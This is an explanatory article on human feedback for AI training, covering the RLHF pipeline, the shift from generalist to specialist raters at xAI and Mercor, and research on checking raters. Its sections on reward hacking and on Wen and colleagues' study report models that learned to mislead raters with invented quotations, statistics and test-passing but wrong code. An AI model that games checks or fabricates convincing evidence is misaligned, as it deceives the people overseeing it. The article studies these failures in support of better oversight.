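# Keeping human feedback providers competent as AI models improve

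## What do human feedback providers do, and how has the work changed?

In AI development, human feedback is people's judgement of a model's outputs, which developers use to train and test models. A language model trained only to predict internet text will continue whatever text it receives, which is not the same as answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, gave the right name but continued with text about Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, which had gone through further training, named the president, gave the dates of both terms and stopped. Much of that further training depends on people who tell the developer which outputs are better.

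A feedback provider is anyone whose judgement of model outputs helps train or test a model. Most feedback providers are raters, who compare, score or label outputs. A crowd worker is a rater who joins through an open online platform without proof of specialist knowledge. A domain expert, such as a physician judging medical answers, has professional training in the subject. Red-teamers look for harmful or faulty behaviour, usually by writing prompts meant to provoke it.

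All of this work depends on the person being able to tell a good output from a bad one. Nearly any careful reader can do this for a short story or a polite email. It is much less safe to assume that the person can judge a bond valuation or a legal brief, and developers now want feedback on both.

### One judgement, from prompt to changed model

The best-known way of training on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the version that most later work started from. OpenAI used it to train its InstructGPT models, which came out some months before ChatGPT. The human feedback came from about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling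 company.

One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. Suppose the model writes two stories, one in which the bear settles on the beach for good and one in which it goes home, as the prompt asked. A rater picks the second. The next stage receives only the prompt, the two stories and the rater's choice, not the reasons for it. To get more comparisons from each reading, OpenAI had its labellers rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields six to 36 pairs.

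The pairs then train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs in place of a person. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, $r$. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns a higher probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the reward model scored the second bear story, which the rater chose, one point higher than the first, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scored the first story one point higher, the penalty is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

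In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person judges these answers. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran the final stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels. They also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted far from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. With enough optimisation, a language model will produce text that scores well but reads badly, which Lambert discusses as over-optimisation.

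So the rater's choice about the bear slightly affects every story the model writes afterwards, including those no rater will see. Mistaken choices spread in the same way. If raters regularly approve wrong outputs (false positives), the reward model learns to score that kind of error highly and the language model learns to produce it. Nothing in the pipeline corrects this, because the raters' choices are its only standard of quality.

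### Writing answers, rubrics and attacks

In 2022, the contractors wrote answers as well as comparing them. Before ranking any answers, they wrote example answers by hand for the language model to imitate, covering about 13,000 prompts. They also wrote many of the prompts, because OpenAI's customers did not yet send the older models many plain instructions. Recognising the better of two answers is often easier than writing one, which requires being able to do the task. Many people can tell a good joke from a bad one, for example, but couldn't write a joke themselves. This is one reason comparison became so useful to developers, since a model can in principle learn to write better than its raters, as long as they can still tell which answer is better.

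The contractors also filled in a short form on each output, with a score for overall quality from one to seven and a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer made up facts or broke a constraint in the instruction. OpenAI stopped asking them whether an output was potentially harmful, because Ouyang and colleagues found that this took too much speculation about how somebody would later use the text, which the contractors had no way of knowing.

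That form was the same for every prompt. A rubric, by contrast, is a written list of criteria for grading outputs, usually tailored to one task. For a brief in an employment case, the criteria might be that the brief applies the right filing deadline, addresses the strongest precedent on the other side, and cites only cases that exist. Only someone who knows employment law can write that list. Once it exists, people with less training can apply much of it, and so can an AI rater, a model that judges model outputs.

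Someone also has to check the raters' work. The usual method is to compare a rater's judgements with gold labels, which are trusted answers. When OpenAI screened applicants for the InstructGPT project, it compared their labels with the researchers' own. Where nobody has a trusted answer, developers measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same judgement of the same item, usually with a correction for chance. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so, leaving ties aside, the labellers' agreement was a bit less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy, because raters who share a blind spot will agree on the wrong answer.

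Red-teaming requires different skills. A red-teamer needs ingenuity to think of an attack, such as a series of innocent-looking requests whose answers add up to instructions for a weapon. They then have to judge whether the model's reply would actually help a criminal, which takes knowledge of the subject, at least once the model's replies are good enough to look plausible to an outsider.

### Why developers began to look for specialists

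The InstructGPT prompts were everyday requests. In the set OpenAI used for the reward model, 45.6% of prompts asked the model to generate text and 11.2% asked for ideas. Over 96% of the whole dataset was in English. OpenAI's screening test suited these prompts. It was meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs, and a careful reader of any profession could have these qualities.

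This kind of feedback becomes less useful as models improve, because a comparison teaches the reward model something only if the rater sees a difference that matters. Choosing a complete bear story over one with no ending teaches it something clear, but choosing between two complete, fluent and charming stories comes down to taste. Taste still matters to a company with a consumer product, and Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. But once a model handles everyday requests well, most of its remaining faults are in harder material, where a general rater may not notice them.

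In coding and mathematics, meanwhile, developers found a way to do much of the training without raters. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert and colleagues named in their 2024 work on Tülu 3, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The model can make thousands of attempts, each scored within moments, and the score does not depend on whether an answer sounds convincing. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) links the success of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and code to such rewards.

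The amount of computing used for the method grew quickly. By Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of graphics-processor time on the reinforcement learning for R1, around 5% of what it had used to train the underlying model. By 2026, single research experiments on such training could take between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. These figures show where the effort went, though not how many raters a developer employs. Lambert describes RLHF as now just one part of the work done on a model after its initial training.

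Coding and mathematics also still need people to pick the problems and make sure that the tests catch wrong solutions, though this is a different job from reading large numbers of programs. A model can learn to pass a weak test without solving the problem, for instance by returning the exact output that the test expects. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the same survey notes that verified rewards have made it more visible.

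Automatic checks and general raters do not handle professional work well when it has no answer key. No program can run a financial memo to test whether it is right, and a reader without training in finance can judge whether the memo is clear but not whether it values the company sensibly. Feedback on such work needs a professional, and the work has grown from a paragraph of chat into a document that might take a person hours to produce. The professional may have to assemble a realistic task, including the documents a colleague would have, and write the rubric before grading the result. Grading can be the smallest part of the job.

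### xAI's tutors

Few developers have made this change as visibly as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which calls the feedback providers for its Grok chatbot "AI tutors". On 12 September 2025, it emailed at least 500 members of its data annotation team to tell them their jobs were ending. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) cites Business Insider, which had seen the messages. In the email, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, xAI said it no longer needed most generalist tutors and referred to a "strategic pivot". The workers lost access to its systems immediately but would be paid until their contracts ended or until 30 November.

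The next day xAI posted that specialist tutors were "adding huge value" and that it would immediately increase their number tenfold. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports that the specialists were to label and annotate material and supply their own data, including audio recordings and video sessions. The post did not include a starting number, so outsiders cannot tell how many people this meant.

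The recruiting went ahead and became very specific. In March 2026, xAI was looking for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to teach Grok financial modelling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). The areas included distressed investing, syndicating leveraged loans (splitting a loan to an indebted company among several lenders) and mortgage-backed bonds. Very few of the people who could judge the bear story would be able to assess an answer about any of these.

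In early June 2026, xAI paused its hiring of specialists. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) attributes the news to people with knowledge of the matter and describes the pause as a possible shift in how the company develops its technology. Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, reports that Bloomberg's sources did not expect the pause to be permanent and connected it with a human resources department that could not keep up with the volume of applicants. The pause covered finance, law, science and engineering, and creative fields. It came during a reorganisation after xAI's merger with SpaceX, and after further layoffs in March and the departure of two managers who had led specialist training. These reports don't show whether the specialists had improved Grok. xAI kept the team, and less than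 a week later an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink service took charge of it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) put the team's size at hundreds of experts.

### The market for expert feedback

xAI is unusual in hiring so many of these people itself. Its rivals, as Bloomberg Law notes, typically rely on large numbers of contractors from outside firms. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers of this kind and OpenAI and Meta among their clients. Coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists all find work through them, some after a layoff and some as a second job in the evenings. The work is precarious, whatever the hourly rate.

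More is public about Mercor, a San Francisco company that investors valued at $10 billion in November 2025, than about any other firm. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes its business. Applicants submit a form and do an interview with an AI system, and Mercor's staff then review the interview. Contractors give a model a professional task, such as a financial memo or a legal brief, and grade the result with a detailed rubric. Mercor said it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States. Some worked ten hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that lasted weeks or months.

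In January 2026, hourly rates in Mercor's listings ranged from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. The company said it paid an average of $86 an hour and a total of about $2 million a day. At that average, $2 million pays for about 23,000 hours of work, equivalent to roughly 2,900 people working eight-hour days, or about a tenth of the headcount of 30,000.

Rates at the top of the market have since risen. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported in October that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Rates also vary widely, even within a field. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks these platforms' public listings, found on 4 December 2026 that advertised rates for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents ran from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another. The site earns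 money by referring applicants, and advertised rates are not the same as what people earn, so these figures best indicate what recruiters think they must offer.

Some feedback work is still general. One Mercor contractor in Angelo's article, who had a background in news and social-media marketing, spent her time transcribing what happens in videos and rating the quality of generated ones. Raters don't need a professional licence to notice errors such as a generated hand with six fingers.

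### What companies claim for expertise, and what they have measured

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fortune that the real opportunity lies in teaching models "what only humans know—judgment, nuance, and taste." xAI used the phrase "huge value". Both companies had an interest in making these claims, since Mercor sells access to experts and xAI was recruiting them. Experts' high pay is somewhat better evidence of their value, because the developers paying them must expect something in return. But it is evidence only of what developers expect, and they may also pay for an expert because nobody cheaper can do the task.

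Mercor does publish a measurement, the AI Productivity Index (Apex), which tests models on tasks and rubrics that its experts helped write in medicine, law, management consulting and investment banking. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the top score when Angelo wrote, 64.2% overall and 59.7% in investment banking, and Mercor concluded that no model met its bar for working autonomously. Apex measures how well a model does professional work, but not how much of that ability came from experts' feedback, which is the question at issue.

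The evidence that human feedback in general improves a model is much firmer. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, which has the same design but was also trained on human feedback. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have stuck to a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. To check that the models were not merely matching the preferences of the people who graded them, OpenAI brought in a second group who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

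However, the 40 contractors were not hired as domain experts, so the result is little evidence of what a lawyer or a banker would add. The second group came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened labellers did. Screening therefore did not increase agreement on everyday prompts, though it may have had other benefits, such as selecting labellers who were better at spotting harmful content.

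A developer could measure what expertise adds by giving the same prompts to domain experts and general raters, training a separate copy of one model on each group's judgements, and comparing the copies on questions with known answers. Angelo's article mentions no such trial of Mercor's experts, and xAI announced its tenfold expansion without giving figures on how much the specialists had improved Grok.

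## How can one tell that raters can no longer judge a model's answers?

RLHF works despite many of the mistakes raters make. The InstructGPT labellers disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of their comparisons, and training on their choices still produced a much better model. But if raters' mistakes follow a pattern, training can raise a model's approval rate without improving its answers.

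### Random and systematic error

Suppose a rater judges well but clicks the wrong button one time in five, whatever the answers look like. Under the reward-model formula, an answer that leads by one point should win 73% of comparisons. The wrong clicks lower that to 64%, and a reward model fitted to these choices estimates the lead at about 0.57 points. The better answer still scores higher, and the developer can detect the difference as reliably as before by collecting roughly three times as many comparisons. Random errors do damage mainly in small datasets, where a few of them can favor the same kind of answer by chance and look like a pattern.

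Suppose that raters never make careless mistakes but believe any answer that quotes statistics. More comparisons only reinforce the reward model's tendency to give such answers high scores. During training, the language model tries many answers, and those with statistics score well whether or not the figures are real. Inventing a figure is easier than answering a hard question correctly, so the model may raise its score mostly by inventing figures. The raters then make more mistakes than before, even though their judgment hasn't changed, because the model now produces more of the answers they misjudge.

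Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If raters approve 90% of the correct answers (54) and 30% of the 40 wrong ones (12), they approve 66 in total. If training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 50% of them (20), total approvals rise to 74 even though the model is no more accurate. The last column below shows a model that reaches the same total by answering more questions correctly.

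| | Before training | Wrong answers more convincing | Model more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 | 73 |
| Correct answers approved | 54 | 54 | 66 |
| Wrong answers approved | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Total approved | 66 | 74 | 74 |
| Wrong share of approved answers | 18% | 27% | 11% |

A developer who sees only the approval total can't tell the last two columns apart.

### An experiment with readers and programmers

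The worry that ordinary RLHF could mislead real raters in this way was mostly theoretical until Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They chose two tasks with answer keys. In one, from the QuALITY dataset, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five readers without a time limit had determined the correct answers. In the other, from the APPS set of programming problems, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

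For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they based the reward on how people check programs. People in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest APPS tests.

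Thirty-five people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers about a passage. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python well judged programs. They had ten minutes per answer and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

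| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The paper's abstract says false positives rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points, and both rates rose by about 60% relative to their starting values. Wen and colleagues calculated the rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise. With the specific reward model, the readers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance.

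The raters made more errors after RLHF even though they worked at least as hard. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people.

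Wen and colleagues then read the answers to see what had changed. Before RLHF, the model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was plausible. On a question about open-access journals, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and a rater agreed because of the statistics. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on running tests instead. Wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. In one example, a rater accepted the trained model's program even though it passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

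The best evidence that the flawed reward caused this comes from a further run in which Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness. The model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. They also tried a classifier based on a model's internal activations. In earlier research, this kind of classifier had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly, but here it did little better than guessing.

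The models had only 7 billion parameters and are now long out of date. They were not smarter than their raters, so this failure does not require an advanced model. The time limits matter more for how widely the result applies. Unhurried readers had produced the QuALITY answer key, so the task was too hard for people with three minutes but not for people in general. Some real feedback is even more hurried, since Wen and colleagues estimate that Chatbot Arena's visitors may spend around a minute on a judgement. The study covered only two tasks, and it did not compare raters of different ability or try feedback more detailed than right or wrong. Developers now train models to code largely against automatic tests, so the programming result is most useful as a warning about weak tests.

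### Checks against known answers

Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because they had gold labels. A developer can run the same check by mixing gold-labelled answers into raters' ordinary work.

Overall accuracy on these items can be misleading, however. A rater who approves every answer scores 60% when the model is right 60% of the time and 95% when it is right 95% of the time, so the rater appears to improve with the model without ever catching an error. Developers therefore need to measure the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. They also need to measure how many correct answers raters reject, because a rater who rejects everything has no false positives.

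False positive rates become harder to measure as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, 1,000 gold-labelled answers include only 50 wrong ones. A measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so a rise to 40% could go unnoticed. An older model would supply more errors, but these can be easier for raters to catch. In the QuALITY experiment, raters approved 41.0% of the older model's wrong answers and 65.1% of the newer one's on the same questions, so a developer who kept testing raters on the older answers would have seen no deterioration.

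Both measures also depend on correct gold labels. If the people who write the labels miss the same errors as the raters, a false positive counts as a correct judgement.

### Checks without an answer key

Some checks need only a difference between models that the developer already knows about. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a suitable set of Anthropic models, which had the same basic design and ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. People could bring any text-based task to Anthropic's interface, which showed two responses by default, and they usually had to pick the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic used the interface to compare models as well as to collect feedback.

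With models like these, a developer can check whether raters still prefer the more capable model when both models are strong. Suppose raters clearly prefer the 13-billion-parameter model to the next smaller one but choose almost at random between it and the 52-billion-parameter model, although separate tests show that the largest is better. Their comparisons then carry little information about the improvement between the two largest models.

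A near-even split may also mean that the prompts were too easy, as with two equally good bear stories. Prompts that only the stronger model gets right make a fairer test. A clear preference doesn't guarantee that raters can judge the answers, either. Wen and colleagues' raters approved the trained models' answers more often even though those answers were barely more correct, so it is worth including pairs of models known to be equally accurate.

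Another check is to show a rater the same item twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF may often record answers from people who have no genuine preference to report. They examined pairs of ratings that one person had given to identical or similar material, on a 100-point scale, in two public datasets. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same exchange, a greeting followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version at 0.

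Inconsistent scores for greetings are unsurprising, because greetings give a rater almost nothing to judge. Inconsistent scores for value judgements are a bigger problem for developers. One rater gave a model's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could look balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind at the time. Questions like this have no gold label, so a changed score may be the only visible sign that the rating doesn't mean much.

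In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Averaging would largely cancel random swings, but not this shared lean toward lower scores. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for traits that would identify such raters in advance, including demographic and psychological ones, but these explained almost nothing.

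The consistent raters were not necessarily right. Somebody who scores every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, and a few people like that would make the consistent group look stricter. Some samples were also small, with only seven pairs of prompts in the comparison of similar wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

Repeat items also fail to catch mistakes that a rater makes consistently. If a rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant emotionally supportive, their scores will be stable but measure the wrong thing. To detect this, the developer has to ask raters how they understand the criterion, or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

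Another clue is whether raters favour answers for their length or style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of two answers used a structured format such as a list, people picked it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they picked it 54.4% of the time. These figures alone don't show bad judgement, since a list may be the better answer to many questions.

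Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of reward models. The two conflicted in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and for vagueness. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, while the reward models favoured them. With lists, however, the reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time and rarely conflicted with the human majority, so people were responding to format as well.

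These results add a step to the account Wen and colleagues gave in 2024. A weak tendency in raters' choices can become a strong one in the reward model, which is then used to train the language model. A developer who finds that raters only slightly prefer jargon therefore can't assume that the effect on the language model will also be slight.

Developers can use rewritten pairs to test the raters themselves. If a rater's verdict changes when only the formatting does, the verdict was not based on the content. But the test covers only the features that somebody thought to vary, and few developers would have included the number of helper functions before Wen and colleagues found that their model had started writing fewer of them. Even a rater who ignores style can miss a factual error.

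### Why agreement is weak evidence

A fall in inter-rater agreement is worth investigating, although well-informed experts also disagree on hard professional questions. High agreement is harder to interpret because raters may be making the same mistakes. If three raters each approve 30% of wrong answers and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote approves about 22% of those answers. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority still approves 30%, even though the raters agree perfectly.

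Wen and colleagues' programming data contain a mild case of this. Two raters' judgements of the same programs correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than raters' judgements did with actual correctness (0.49). The raters used similar methods, mostly a few simple tests, so a program that passed one person's tests was likely to pass another's. Checking agreement would have made these raters look more reliable than they were.

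### AI research and the limits of measurement

All of these checks take more work or become less certain as tasks get longer and more open-ended. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had this problem with tasks from AI research. In June 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, which would have required more hard tasks to do by testing alone (METR, 2026). On a separate open-ended research task, METR's staff could still see faults, such as poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

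New tasks of this kind are expensive because METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That is over $300 an hour, far above the average of $86 that Mercor said it paid its contractors, and it doesn't include the cost of designing the tasks.

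The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes some of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

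Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. It doesn't explain how this fits with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to run.

METR's researchers rate the answers in the design task, and they have only their own judgement to go by. This works well while the designs are plainly bad, because an expert can point to what is wrong. Borderline designs are riskier to judge, since a slightly more convincing write-up could lead raters to accept a flawed design, and nobody can check their verdict by running a program. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

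A developer also can't assume that progress on checkable tasks carries over to harder-to-check ones. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real work from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, and people disagree about how to interpret the gap. METR could learn something about its own raters by slipping in designs it knows are flawed and counting how many they approve, though flaws people plant may be easier to spot than flaws models produce.

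## Do experts give better feedback than crowd workers?

When raters start to miss a model's mistakes, one remedy is to hire subject experts. Experts cost far more than crowd workers, and for almost twenty years researchers have suggested a cheaper option, which is to ask several non-experts the same question and combine their answers.

### The case for the crowd

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues tested this suggestion on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. For each item in five language tasks, they collected ten labels from anonymous workers to compare with existing expert labels. In one task, people scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. A single expert's emotion scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with the other experts' scores, compared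 with 0.42 for a single worker's. One expert was therefore better than one worker, but on average the pooled scores of four workers matched an expert. The workers' 7,000 scores cost two dollars in total.

The number of crowd workers needed to match one expert varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while surprise required nine. For fear, even ten fell slightly short.

In another task, workers read 177 passages and decided whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. Their majority vote differed from the expert label on only one passage, and there the expert label was wrong. It classified the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers rejected it.

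These tasks suited a crowd because they required ordinary reading and every answer was a number or a choice from a short list. The workers also tended to make different mistakes, so combining their answers helped.

### What voting can and can't fix

Suppose that each rater is right with probability $p$ and that raters' mistakes are unrelated. A majority of $n$ raters, where $n$ is odd, is then right with probability

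$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ raters are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ that forms a majority. If each rater is right 65% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 72% of the time, among five about 76%, and among eleven about 85%. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, as long as each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows and approaches certainty.

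Majority voting reduces accuracy when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. Some items, such as an incorrect program that passes every simple test, mislead most people. If each rater has a 40% chance of judging such an item correctly, a majority vote of five raters is right about 32% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 25%. This happens even when the raters work separately.

A rater's average accuracy can hide items that mislead most raters. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on ordinary items and 40% of the time on misleading ones, and three items in eight are misleading. Each rater then averages 65%. A majority vote of five raters is right on 71% of items, compared with 76% if raters were 65% accurate on every item. Eleven raters also reach only 71%, because the losses on misleading items cancel nearly all the gains on ordinary ones. A very large crowd would get every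 ordinary item right and every misleading item wrong, for a total of 62.5%, which is lower than a single rater's 65%.

A developer choosing between one expert and five crowd workers therefore needs to know what share of the items mislead untrained people, which average accuracy doesn't measure. That share may grow as models improve, because people catch the obvious errors first and developers then train models not to make them.

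### Factual errors in fluent answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how people react to planted factual errors. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions and edited the results by hand. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each type came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. For a question about stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

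The raters were 377 crowd workers and 20 people whom Wu and Aji call experts. These 20 had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not chosen for their knowledge of the topics. Raters compared two versions of an answer at a time and picked the better one or declared a tie. Wu and Aji used these choices to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. An answer rated 100 points above another has an expected score of about 64% against it, with a tie counting as half a win.

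| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Master's graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

By these ratings, the full-length correct answer would score 59% against the one with major errors when crowd workers judge, and 83% when the graduates do. The crowd workers rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one, while the graduates rated it below. Neither group did well with subtle mistakes. By the graduates' ratings, the correct answer would score only 54% against the one with a single minor error.

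This is weaker evidence for expertise than it looks. The graduates judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less certain. They also spent about two minutes on each comparison, whereas the crowd workers' interface enforced only a 20-second wait, so the graduates may have read more carefully. Wu and Aji had also removed questions that needed specialist knowledge, and people without a degree could doubt Floga too. Telling crowd workers to look for factual errors may not be enough to improve their feedback. When Wu and Aji asked them to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, their judgements did not improve significantly.

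### Graduate science

Even careful non-specialists do poorly on graduate-level science questions. GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. People who had a PhD in the relevant field or were studying for one got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. Highly skilled people from outside the field spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

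*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, consists of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. A majority vote among those outsiders would have been wrong on every question. Because Diamond selects for this pattern, it can't show how common such questions are in ordinary feedback work. But it does show that most people in a competent group can get the same question wrong, and can do so on many questions, even with time, motivation and a search engine.

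GPQA is no longer a useful test of models. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the best models passed the experts within roughly a year. By September 2026, Vals AI had stopped testing new models for its public leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), because scores had reached a ceiling. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first with 95.45%.

The experts' scores cover all 448 questions and the models' scores cover only Diamond, so they aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a specialist who disagrees with a leading model about a short question of this kind should now probably check their own answer first. Experts may be more useful for checking the test itself. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with experts to re-grade models' work on leading physics benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They found broken evaluations,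 and models close to the maximum score.

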